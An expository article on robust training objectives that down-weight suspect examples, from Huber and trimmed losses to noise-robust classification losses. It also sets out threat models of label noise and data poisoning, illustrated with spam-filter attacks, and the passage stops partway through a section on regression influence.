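# Robust training objectives that discount outliers, and choosing a defence from a threat model

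## Bad training data and the threats behind it

Robust training objectives make a machine-learning model learn less from examples that look wrong. Large training sets usually contain some bad examples, such as a photograph of a truck labelled "automobile", a garbled sensor reading, or an email someone wrote to wreck a spam filter. Discounting suspect examples helps against some of these faults but does little against others. Anyone comparing defences therefore first needs a threat model, which is a statement of what may go wrong or who may attack.

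### How one example can dominate training

In supervised learning a model $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ trains on $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's prediction lies from the label. The standard approach, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, write out as a formula, is to look for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

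$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i; \theta), y_i)$$

The usual search method is gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each example (the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest), averages the gradients, and moves $\theta$ a little in the opposite direction. The average multiplies each gradient by the same factor, $1/N$, which is the example's sample weight.

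One bad record can dominate training even when every record has equal weight. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to ten measurements $z$ under the square loss $(\theta - z)^2$. Nine measurements are 10, and the tenth is 1,000 because somebody left out a decimal point. At $\theta = 10$, the nine good records have a gradient of zero and the bad one has a gradient of $2(10 - 1000) = -1980$, so the whole step comes from the typing error. Training settles at the mean, 109, which is far from all ten measurements.

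Average-loss training gives poor estimates when the data contain outliers, which *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) attributes to its dependence on the sample mean. The choice of loss also affects sensitivity to outliers. A loss that only counts whether a classification is right or wrong is at most 1 per example, but minimising it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. Practitioners instead use square, logistic or hinge losses, which are unbounded and, according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), much more sensitive to outliers.

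Neural-network classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for that label has size $1 - p$. An example with $p = 0.99$ contributes 0.01, and one with $p = 0.01$ contributes 0.99, as much as 99 of the well-fitted examples together. Late in training, when the model fits most of the data, the few badly fitted examples supply most of the gradient. If their labels are wrong, the network goes on to learn them. Deep networks have the capacity to do so; Li and colleagues cite experiments in which such networks fitted randomised labels perfectly.

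The classical remedy is to give a small weight to any observation with an unusually large error and then run gradient descent as before. *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (2017) illustrates this on a small two-parameter problem. A robust loss function limits or reduces the influence of badly fitted examples, and a trimmed loss leaves out a fixed share of the examples with the highest loss.

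### Wrong or merely rare

An outlier, a training example that does not fit the pattern of the rest, can be correct, but all of these remedies treat a bad fit as a warning sign. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains how correct outliers arise when classes differ greatly in size. Networks learn to recognise the common classes first and tend to assign members of rare classes to common ones, so a correctly labelled example of a rare class has a high loss for much the same reason as a mislabelled example of a common one. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) compared the losses of these two groups and found a large overlap.

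Li and colleagues take a measure of memorisation from earlier work by Feldman that has the same ambiguity. An example's score is the probability that the model predicts its label after training with the example, minus that probability after training without it. A mislabelled picture tends to score high because nothing else in the data would lead a model to that label, but a correct, one-of-a-kind picture also tends to score high. Li and colleagues complain that existing frameworks group the two together. To study them separately, *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) had to construct datasets of 60% typical examples, 20% atypical examples and 20% examples with shuffled labels.

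### Where wrong examples come from

Four sources of bad training data matter when choosing a defence: random error, systematic human error, an attacker who does not know which defence is in place, and an attacker who does. Label noise means wrong labels that arise without an attacker.

Random error is easy to model. Under uniform (or symmetric) noise at rate $\varepsilon$ with $K$ classes, a label stays correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and changes to each of the other $K - 1$ classes with probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, 60% of a class's examples keep the right label and about 4.4% get each wrong one. The correct pattern stands out easily because the errors are spread evenly across nine classes.

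People confuse things that resemble each other, so the probability of a given wrong label depends on the true class. In the extreme version, pair noise, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the label of one similar class. At 40% noise, 60% of the class's examples are labelled correctly and 40% carry that one wrong label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) calls this harder than uniform noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible. Noise can also depend on the individual input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

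Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, studied human labelling errors. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three to an image, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%. If the workers had erred independently and uniformly, the vote would have left only about 6% of the labels wrong (a rough estimate, not a figure from the study), so several workers evidently made mistakes on the same images. Workers confused "truck" and "automobile" roughly 25 to 30% of the time, far above the rate for other classes. In the companion set with 100 classes, they mistook about a fifth of the snakes and worms for each other.

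The noise rate alone describes a dataset poorly. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded clean inputs with blur, static or missing values, then had a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when fallible labellers made errors at comparable rates.

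Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change the trained model. The contamination fraction is the share of the training set that is wrong or planted. An attacker who ignores defences may plant examples that stand out, and many defences rely on this, including data sanitization, which removes suspect examples before training. But an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, for example by planting examples whose loss stays just below the cutoff of a trimmed loss. Such an adaptive attack can defeat a method that handles random errors well at the same contamination fraction, so results on label noise are weak evidence about security.

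### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and stage of access. The terms here follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), another survey with much the same scheme.

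Poisoning attacks can be divided into three kinds by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model to make it unusable. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs chosen by the attacker. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks usually show up in routine performance figures. A targeted or backdoor attack, however, can leave clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test data) almost unchanged.

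An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the data, the model and the training procedure, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box. Both surveys recommend testing a defence against an attacker with full knowledge as the worst case, although such knowledge is often unrealistic to assume.

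Capability covers which parts of the training data the attacker can change, and how much of it. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls examples but not their labels. The standard example is malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label poisoning gets past any check that only tests whether the labels are right.

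An attacker can act while a model is being trained or once it is in use. During training, the attacker can leave corrupted material on the web for data-collecting programs to pick up, or send it directly to whoever compiles the dataset, two routes that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. Cinà and colleagues add a worse case, in which the victim outsources training and the attacker runs the whole procedure. A robust loss doesn't help there, because the attacker decides whether to apply it. Once the model is in use, the attacker can alter an input so that the model misjudges it, which is called evasion. Backdoor poisoning requires access at both stages, because the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger and must present that trigger later.

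### A spam filter that learns from its users

When an email provider retrains its filter on user reports, some of those reports will be wrong. Some errors are accidental and close to random, but others follow a pattern. According to *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's account of Google's own filtering, if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies can enter the training set labelled as legitimate unless engineers select the training data carefully. Bulk mail poses a different problem because some people want it and others do not, so two users can honestly give the same message opposite labels.

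Spammers use label flipping to get spam past filters. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly flagged masses of spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an attacker who cannot change the labels. They targeted SpamBayes, which scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labels them as spam and trains on them. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and an ordinary word appears in 1% of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw spam score is 0. If the attacker adds 101 messages containing the word, it appears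 in about 2% of spam, and its raw score rises to roughly 2/(2+1), or 0.66. The same happens to every other word in the attack that was equally common in legitimate mail and absent from spam.

In the experiments, adding 101 such messages to 10,000 (about 1%) made the filter useless to most users. The small percentage somewhat understates the amount of text the attack added. At 2% of the messages, one version contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, meant to block a particular message such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

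| Attack on the filter | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass "not spam" reports (Bursztein) | Get spam through | That reports feed the filter | False labels | Training |
| Dictionary attack (Nelson and colleagues) | Make the filter unusable | The victim's language | Message text, not labels | Training |
| Focused attack (Nelson and colleagues) | Block chosen messages | Part of their wording | Message text, not labels | Training |
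| Hidden padding (Bursztein) | Get one message through | How Gmail displays attachments | The message itself | Use |

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences and reported that one greatly reduced the damage from the dictionary attack. They also wrote that an attacker could adjust the messages to escape detection by size or word distribution, and that they chose not to pursue that arms race. Their evidence therefore covers an attacker who does not adapt. A technique's coverage is the range of faults and attacks it has been shown to work against, and it is often much narrower than the word "robust" suggests.

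The hidden padding in the table is a case of evasion. A spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments, so he added an invisible first one full of reputable domain names. He did not need to influence the training data, and a filter trained on flawless labels would have faced the same message. Robust objectives act on training data and do not by themselves protect a model against inputs altered at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list trimmed losses as a mitigation for availability poisoning, and mainly recommend other techniques against evasion, such as training on deliberately altered inputs.

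## How a training objective reduces the weight of a suspect example

Most robust objectives make one change to ordinary training. They pass each example's loss $f_i(\theta)$ through a function $\rho$ that flattens as the loss grows, and then minimise the average of the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(f_i(\theta))$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $\rho(f_i)$ is $\rho'(f_i)\,\nabla f_i$, which is the original gradient multiplied by the slope of $\rho$ at the example's current loss. That slope is the sample weight (leaving aside the common factor $1/N$), so an example counts in full where $\rho$ has a slope of 1 and has no effect on training where $\rho$ is flat.

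The weight depends on both the example and the model, because an example's loss changes when the model changes. A bad model therefore produces bad weights, which cause most of the practical problems with these objectives.

### Five measurements

Suppose five measurements of the same quantity read 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, and the 60 is a mistake. Under the square loss the best estimate is the mean, 20.

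The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, grows more slowly. Write $e$ for the residual, the recorded value minus the model's prediction. The loss is the usual square up to a threshold $k$ and a straight line beyond it:

$$\rho_H(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & |e| \le k \\ k|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & |e| > k \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve never exceeds $k$, so no single measurement can pull on the estimate harder than that. With $k = 1.5$, the estimate $\theta$ has to balance four ordinary residuals against one capped pull:

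$$(9-\theta)+(10-\theta)+(10-\theta)+(11-\theta)+1.5 = 0$$

The Huber estimate is 10.375. If the bad reading were 6,000 instead of 60, the mean would rise to 1,208, but the Huber estimate would not change. It is still a little too high because the cap limits the bad reading's influence without removing it. A trimmed loss that leaves out the worst-fitting reading gives exactly 10.

A computer can find 10.375 without knowing in advance which residuals exceed the threshold. The standard method is iteratively reweighted least squares, which Fox and Weisberg (2018) describe in *Robust Regression in R*. The software fits the model, computes a weight for each record from its residual, refits with those weights and repeats until the estimate settles. For a loss written in terms of $e$, the weight is the slope of the loss at $e$ divided by $e$, which equals $\rho'(f)$ when $f = e^2/2$. For the Huber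 loss, the weight is 1 up to the threshold and $k/|e|$ beyond it.

Starting from the mean, the successive estimates are 20, 12.97, 10.91, 10.46 and 10.38. In the first round even the good readings get low weights, between 0.14 and 0.17, because 20 fits them badly too. The 60 gets 0.04, and that difference is enough to move the estimate toward the good readings. At the end the good readings have weight 1 and the 60 has weight 0.03.

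This procedure cannot increase the Huber loss. As *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (2020) points out, it is a case of majorization-minimization. Each round replaces each example's Huber curve with a parabola that touches it at the current residual and lies on or above it everywhere else, so any step that lowers the sum of the parabolas also lowers the Huber loss.

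### Weight curves for regression

The table gives the main choices for regression. Its last column assumes that ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Objective | Loss | Sample weight | Weight at $\lvert e\rvert$ = 1, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, $k=1.345$ | $e^2/2$ up to $k$, then $k\lvert e\rvert - k^2/2$ | 1 up to $k$, then $k/\lvert e\rvert$ | 1, 0.45, 0.13 |
| Bisquare, $k=4.685$ | $\frac{k^2}{6}\left(1-[1-(e/k)^2]^3\right)$ up to $k$, then $k^2/6$ | $[1-(e/k)^2]^2$ up to $k$, then 0 | 0.91, 0.35, 0 |
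| Welsch, $k=2.11$ | $k^2\left(1-\exp(-e^2/2k^2)\right)$ | $\exp(-e^2/2k^2)$ | 0.89, 0.36, almost 0 |
| Truncated, $k=2.5$ | $\min(e^2/2,\ k^2/2)$ | 1 up to $k$, then 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Trimmed, keeping $m$ of $N$ | Sum of the $m$ smallest $e^2/2$ | 1 for the $m$ smallest losses, 0 for the rest | Depends on the other records |

Bisquare is a redescending loss. Koller and Mächler (2024), in *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase*, use "redescending" only for losses whose pull returns to exactly zero beyond some finite residual, the rejection point. The Welsch loss doesn't meet this definition because its weight only approaches zero, though in practice the difference is tiny.

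The thresholds come from a calculation about clean data. According to Fox and Weisberg, 1.345 and 4.685 standard deviations give 95% efficiency when the errors are normal, which means roughly that the robust fit needs 100 clean records to be as precise as least squares is with 95. A lower threshold resists outliers better but uses clean data less efficiently.

That standard deviation also has to be estimated, and outliers distort the usual formula. For the five measurements, the formula gives about 22, so the Huber threshold would be about 30 and the Huber estimate about 17.5, hardly better than the mean. The common remedy is to divide the median absolute residual by 0.6745. With residuals measured from the median, 10, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.5.

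The choice of curve can matter on real data. Fox and Weisberg predict the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education, and two of the occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, lower the income coefficient. Least squares gives 0.599 with the two included and 0.867 without them. With all 45 included, Huber gives 0.701 and bisquare 0.783, so Huber undoes a bit over a third of the effect and bisquare about two thirds. The weights don't show whether the two records are wrong or merely unusual.

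*Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (Gagnon and Desgagné, 2024) shows a larger gap in a small experiment on rats, which relates the time to cross a box to the number of electric shocks. The bisquare line passes through most of the points, while outliers pull both the least-squares and Huber lines away. In Bayesian versions of the analysis, the slope was −0.41 with the bisquare loss and −0.61 with ordinary normal errors. The dataset had many outliers for its size, and they were not far from the other points. Capping each record's pull works least well in this situation, because many capped pulls add up.

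A drawback of redescending losses such as bisquare is that the answer can depend on where the fit starts. The Huber loss is convex, and for the models in these examples any starting point leads to the same answer. Suppose the software fits the five measurements with bisquare at $k = 4.685$. If it starts from the mean, 20, every residual exceeds the rejection point, so all five weights are zero and there is nothing left to fit. If it starts from 60, only the bad reading has any weight, and the estimate stays at 60. If it starts from the median, it reaches 10. Fox and Weisberg therefore recommend first computing a rough fit that is very resistant to outliers and starting bisquare from there, a combination known as MM-estimation.

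Recent work on neural networks tries to learn the shape of the loss curve during training instead of fixing it in advance. Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal (2026), in *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss*, use $\ln(1 + (|e|/\sigma)^\alpha)$ and let gradient descent adjust the shape $\alpha$ and the scale $\sigma$ together with the network. For a residual much larger than $\sigma$, the gradient has magnitude of about $\alpha/|e|$, so the residual's influence shrinks as it grows but never reaches zero. A larger $\sigma$ lowers this loss for every residual, even if the model has not improved. The result therefore depends heavily on how the training code initialises and limits the two parameters, and Kundu and colleagues stress initialisation.

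### Trimmed training, step by step

A truncated loss fixes the cutoff, so one has to know what size of loss is suspicious. A trimmed loss instead fixes the number of examples to drop, which requires a guess at what fraction of the data is contaminated.

Finding the best trimmed fit outright is rarely feasible. With 100 examples and 20 to drop, there are more than $10^{20}$ subsets to try. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, credit Shen and Sanghavi with the usual shortcut for machine learning, which alternates between fitting and selecting:

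1. Choose the share of examples to keep, say 80%.
2. Fit the model to all the data.
3. Compute the loss of every example under that model and rank the examples.
4. Keep the 80% with the lowest losses and drop the others.
5. Refit the model to the kept examples.
6. Rank all the examples again, including the dropped ones, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

For the five measurements, the first fit is 20 and the squared residuals are 121, 100, 100, 81 and 1,600. The procedure drops the 60, which has the largest squared residual, and refits to get 10. The 60 still has the largest squared residual under the new fit, so the same measurement is dropped again and the procedure stops.

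Guessing the wrong share of bad readings does some harm even here. If the analyst drops two readings, the procedure removes the 9 along with the 60 and settles at 10.33. If there are two bad readings and the analyst drops only one, the other keeps its full weight. Huber's estimate is distorted less in that case because it caps the influence of each reading.

Neither refitting nor reselecting can raise the total loss of the kept examples, so the procedure always converges, but the result depends on the first fit. For example, a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, might be fitted to four correct records at $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and one wrong record at $x = 10$, $y = 0$. The correct slope is 1. Least squares on all five gives a slope of 0.04, because the record at $x = 10$ has so much leverage that the line passes close to it. The wrong record then has a squared residual of 0.15, and each correct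 record has 0.92, so the trimming step drops a correct record. The refit gives a slope of 0.03, which fits the wrong record even better, so later trimming steps keep it too. Dropping the wrong record instead would have reduced the loss on the kept records to zero.

Huber loss doesn't help in this example if the iteration starts from least squares with a threshold of 1.5, because every residual is below the threshold and every record gets full weight. Fox and Weisberg warn more generally that losses of this family can be vulnerable to high-leverage records. This weakness matters for security because an attacker who can choose the inputs can build such a record on purpose.

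Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first, so ranking examples by loss early in training can separate out many of the mislabelled ones. However, a ranking made too early is close to random, and once the network has memorised the labels, the mislabelled examples no longer have high losses.

### Losses for classification

In classification, the starting loss is cross-entropy, $f = -\log p$, instead of the squared residual, where $p$ is again the probability given to the recorded label. Most robust classification losses are functions of $f$, and their sample weights follow from the slope as before. Each weight in the table measures an example's contribution relative to its contribution under cross-entropy.

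| Loss | Formula | Sample weight | At $p = 0.9$ | At $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | $1-p$ | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $q=0.7$ | $(1-p^q)/q$ | $p^q$ | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, $a=4$ | $-\log p + a(1-p)$ | $(1+ap)/(1+a)$, after rescaling | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Blurry, $\gamma=0.5$ | $-p^\gamma \log p$ | $p^\gamma(1+\gamma\log p)$ | 0.90 | −0.13 |
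| Piecewise-zero, $c=0.02$ | $-\log p$ if $p>c$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $p>c$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy, an example at $p = 0.01$ has 99 times the gradient of one at $p = 0.99$. Mean absolute error multiplies the gradient by an extra factor of $p$, so both examples have a gradient of 0.0099. The gradient is largest for examples the model has half learned, around $p = 0.5$.

That pull is also very small. An untrained classifier with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so every example starts with a weight of about 0.01, whether its label is right or wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes the result: mean absolute error resists label noise much better than cross-entropy, but it trains slowly, tends to underfit, and is often less accurate on clean test data.

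Many later losses are compromises between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. In generalized cross-entropy, the parameter $q$ sets the balance, from cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 to mean absolute error at $q = 1$. At the commonly recommended $q = 0.7$, the loss still discounts a badly fitted example by a factor of 25.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds the two losses, keeping plain cross-entropy to help training converge. As a result, the loss can discount an example only up to a limit, which the constant $a$ sets. With $a = 4$, an example whose label the model gives a probability of zero still counts a fifth as much as one whose label it gives a probability of one.

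Active-passive losses are another kind of compromise. An active loss works only on the probability of the recorded label, and a passive loss also pushes down the probabilities of the other classes explicitly. A typical combination, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, is

$$\alpha\,\frac{-\log p_y}{\sum_{k}-\log p_k} + \beta\,(1-p_y)$$

where $y$ is the recorded label and the sum runs over all classes. The first term is normalized cross-entropy. Dividing by the sum keeps it between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. With more than two classes the sum depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong classes, so no single weight curve in $p$ describes this loss. Normalized losses often underfit on their own, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues report from earlier work, and the second term is there to compensate.

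Lemire Paquin and colleagues also describe a rather different way to keep misfit examples from dominating. Instead of shrinking the pull of badly fitted examples, a loss can keep up the pull of well-fitted ones. They subtract from a loss its average over all possible labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this leaves a linear function of the model's raw scores $z$, the multi-class unhinged loss:

$$-z_y + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_k$$

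With $C = 10$ classes, every example produces a gradient of magnitude 0.9 on its label's score, whatever its $p$, so well-fitted and badly fitted examples have equal weight. Mean absolute error also gives equal weight to examples at $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, but the gradients of this loss are about 90 times as large. Its drawback is that it has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it by inflating the scores. Both losses are symmetric, meaning that their sum over all possible labels is constant, and a theorem on noise tolerance depends on this property.

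### Ignoring a label, or training against it

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) studies two blunter losses, mainly for finding label errors. Piecewise-zero loss is cross-entropy, except that the loss and its gradient are zero when $p$ is at or below a cutoff $c$. Away from the cutoff, its gradients are the same as those of a truncated cross-entropy, so the two are in effect the same training method.

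Blurry loss goes further by giving an example negative weight when $p < e^{-1/\gamma}$, which is about 0.135 for $\gamma = 0.5$. Training then pushes the model *away* from the recorded label. This helps if the label is wrong, but it is quite harmful if the example is hard but correctly labelled, because the model unlearns something true.

Neither loss is well suited to an untrained model. With 100 classes and a cutoff of 0.02, nearly every example would start below the cutoff, and the model might never begin to learn. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore start with ordinary cross-entropy and switch after a delay. For Piecewise-zero loss, a delay of one epoch (one pass through the training data) worked best, and they used it in the rest of their experiments with that loss.

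They also checked whether the gradients behave as the formulas predict, using CIFAR-100, the 100-class companion of CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels corrupted. Under cross-entropy, the corrupted examples had large gradients towards their wrong labels. Piecewise-zero loss reduced nearly all of these gradients to zero, and Blurry loss mostly reversed them. Blurry loss also pushed the model away from most of the *correct* labels, but only in the first epochs. Because the corruption was random, the check is little evidence of how the losses treat wrong labels that look plausible to the model and get a high $p$ from the start.

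### Turning a robust loss into weighted training

Reweighting has appeared so far as a way to compute a robust fit. There is a neater way to see it, in which the weights are unknowns in their own right. Take the truncated loss $\min(f, c)$, and suppose that training may either keep an example and pay its loss $f$, or discard it and pay a fixed price $c$. With a weight $u$ between 0 and 1, the cost is

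$$u f + (1-u)\,c$$

The minimum over $u$ is $\min(f, c)$, reached at $u = 1$ if $f < c$ and $u = 0$ if $f > c$. So minimising the truncated loss is the same problem as minimising a weighted loss plus a penalty for discarding examples.

Black and Rangarajan showed in 1996 that this works for a whole family of robust losses, which researchers in robotics and computer vision have used ever since. Their version turns a robust problem into weighted least *squares*. That suits residuals, but for a classifier it would mean squaring the cross-entropy, which has no sensible interpretation. Talak and colleagues removed the square. In their modified duality, minimising the average of $\rho(f_i)$ is equivalent to

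$$\min_{\theta,\;u_i\in[0,1]}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[u_i f_i(\theta) + \Phi(u_i)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the penalty for reducing an example's weight to $u$. If $r$ is the loss at which $\rho'(r) = u$, then $\Phi(u) = \rho(r) - u r$. For a given model, the best weight is $u_i = \rho'(f_i)$, the same slope as before.

For the equivalence to hold, the slope of $\rho$ must be 1 at zero loss, approach 0 as the loss grows, and decrease throughout. The last condition makes $\rho$ concave, so every tangent line lies on or above the curve, and a step that lowers the weighted loss must also lower the robust loss.

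The Geman-McClure loss, $\rho(f) = cf/(c+f)$, is a smooth example. Its weight is $u = (c/(c+f))^2$, and its penalty for reducing the weight to $u$ is $c(1-\sqrt{u})^2$. With $c = 1$ and a loss of 9, the weight is 0.01. The weighted loss is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.81, which add up to 0.9, the value of $\rho(9)$.

Talak and colleagues present this as a common framework for two literatures that had diverged, and it does cover the regression losses used in robotics as well as mean absolute error and generalized cross-entropy. They also list symmetric cross-entropy among the losses that meet their definition, but it does not, because its weight levels off above zero. Blurry loss, which they do not discuss, cannot fit either, because it gives some examples negative weight and the definition only allows weights between 0 and 1.

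The duality leads directly to a training method, the Adaptive Alternation Algorithm. It starts from an initial model and a robust loss with an adjustable scale $c$, then repeats these steps:

1. Every few rounds, compute the current losses and choose $c$ so that the average weight $\rho_c'(f_i)$ equals a constant $\zeta$. A binary search is enough.
2. Give each example the weight $u_i = \rho_c'(f_i)$.
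3. Hold the weights fixed and take $T$ steps of gradient descent on the weighted loss.
4. Stop if the stopping test succeeds, and otherwise return to the first step.

The rule for $c$ treats each weight as the probability that the example is good. Those probabilities should add up to the number of good examples, so $\zeta$ should be the share of the data that is good. If a user expects 20% bad data, $\zeta$ is 0.8. As the model improves and its losses on good examples shrink, the search can lower $c$, which makes the loss stricter without a schedule set by hand.

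With the truncated loss, this rule sets $c$ so that a share $\zeta$ of the examples falls below it. Trimmed training is therefore a special case of the algorithm, which also offers softer versions of trimming.

With $T = 1$, the weights always match the current model. A larger $T$ saves computation because the training code updates the weights less often, but they may then reflect how well the examples fit an earlier version of the model. The abstract says the update rule removes the need for complex parameter tuning. This slightly overstates the benefit, since Talak and colleagues acknowledge that $\zeta$ is itself a parameter to tune, though they argue that it is easier to guess than $c$. That seems right for random errors at a known rate, but much less so for an attacker, who has no reason to reveal how many examples are planted.

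### Choosing weights to minimise the loss, or to maximise it

All of these methods adjust the example weights to reduce the total loss. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, base their method, ANTIDOTE, on this idea alone. Training chooses both the model and the example weights to minimise the loss, while keeping the weights within a distance $\delta$ of equal weighting.

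If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the weight in a batch of $B$ examples is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\lambda)}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\exp(-f_j/\lambda)}$$

A small inner calculation adjusts $\lambda$ during training to respect the limit $\delta$. When $f$ is cross-entropy, $\exp(-f/\lambda)$ equals $p^{1/\lambda}$, so the weight is that of generalized cross-entropy with $q = 1/\lambda$, divided by its average over the batch. Although the two methods have quite different starting points, they differ mainly in that $\lambda$ changes during training.

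Other distances give a hard threshold, and an example whose loss is above it has no weight until the loss comes down again. The limit $\delta$ controls how far training can discount examples. In the Kullback-Leibler case, setting $\delta = \log(1/(1-r))$ lets training drop at most a share $r$ of the examples, with equal weights for the others. For 20%, $\delta$ is about 0.22. Birrell and Ebrahimi treat this value as a starting point for tuning, because unequal weights also use up some of $\delta$.

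Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the example weights to make the loss as *large* as possible, while still training the model to make it small. The only change to the weight formula is that the minus signs disappear. In a batch with one example at $p = 0.9$ and one at $p = 0.01$, and with $1/\lambda = 0.7$, choosing the weights to minimise the loss gives 1.92 and 0.08 respectively, and choosing them to maximise it swaps the two values.

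Focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma\log p$, shifts weight towards examples with low $p$, as maximising does. At its standard setting of $\gamma = 2$, the example at $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.03 relative to cross-entropy, and the one at $p = 0.01$ has 1.07. Blurry loss does roughly the reverse, reducing the weight of examples with low $p$.

People call both approaches robust, which causes confusion. Maximising guards against a model that does well on average but fails on difficult cases, and it makes sense when those cases are genuine. When labels are wrong, it concentrates training on the errors. In the extreme case, where only the worst-fitting record counts, the best estimate for the five measurements is 34.5, halfway between 9 and 60. Minimising has the opposite weakness, because its estimate of 10 does not reflect the 60 even if that was a correct reading of something rare.

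## What can be proved about these objectives

Recovering 10 from five measurements is a success on one dataset, whereas a proof has to cover a whole class of datasets. The guarantees for robust training differ mainly in how tightly they restrict the bad examples. Some assume that errors occur at random, while others allow an attacker to choose the bad examples after seeing all the good ones.

### Influence and breakdown

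Statisticians have two standard measures of resistance to outliers. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate from a data distribution $F$, and mix in a small share $t$ of records that all equal $z$. The influence of $z$ is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{t}$$

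Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution with all its mass at $z$. The mean moves from $\mu$ to $(1-t)\mu + tz$, so its influence is $z-\mu$, which is unbounded. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, the median's influence has an absolute value of 1.25 wherever the bad records lie, and the Huber estimate's, with $k=1.345$, never exceeds 1.64. If 1% of the records are 1,000 standard deviations away, the mean moves by 10 and the Huber estimate by about 0.016.

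The breakdown point describes heavy contamination: it is the smallest share of the records that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one record is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is close to 0 in a large dataset. The median has a breakdown point of one half. No reasonable estimator of a centre can do better, because once more than half the records are bad, they can be made to look like the good ones. A trimmed loss that drops 20% of the records can fail once more than 20% are bad.

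An estimate can be quite wrong without breaking down. If 40% of the records lie far to the right of normal data, the median stays finite but moves by almost a full standard deviation.

### One extreme input

The Huber loss loses its protection in regression, where the input multiplies the residual. To fit $y=\theta x$, the Huber estimate has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \psi(y_i-\theta x_i)\,x_i = 0$$

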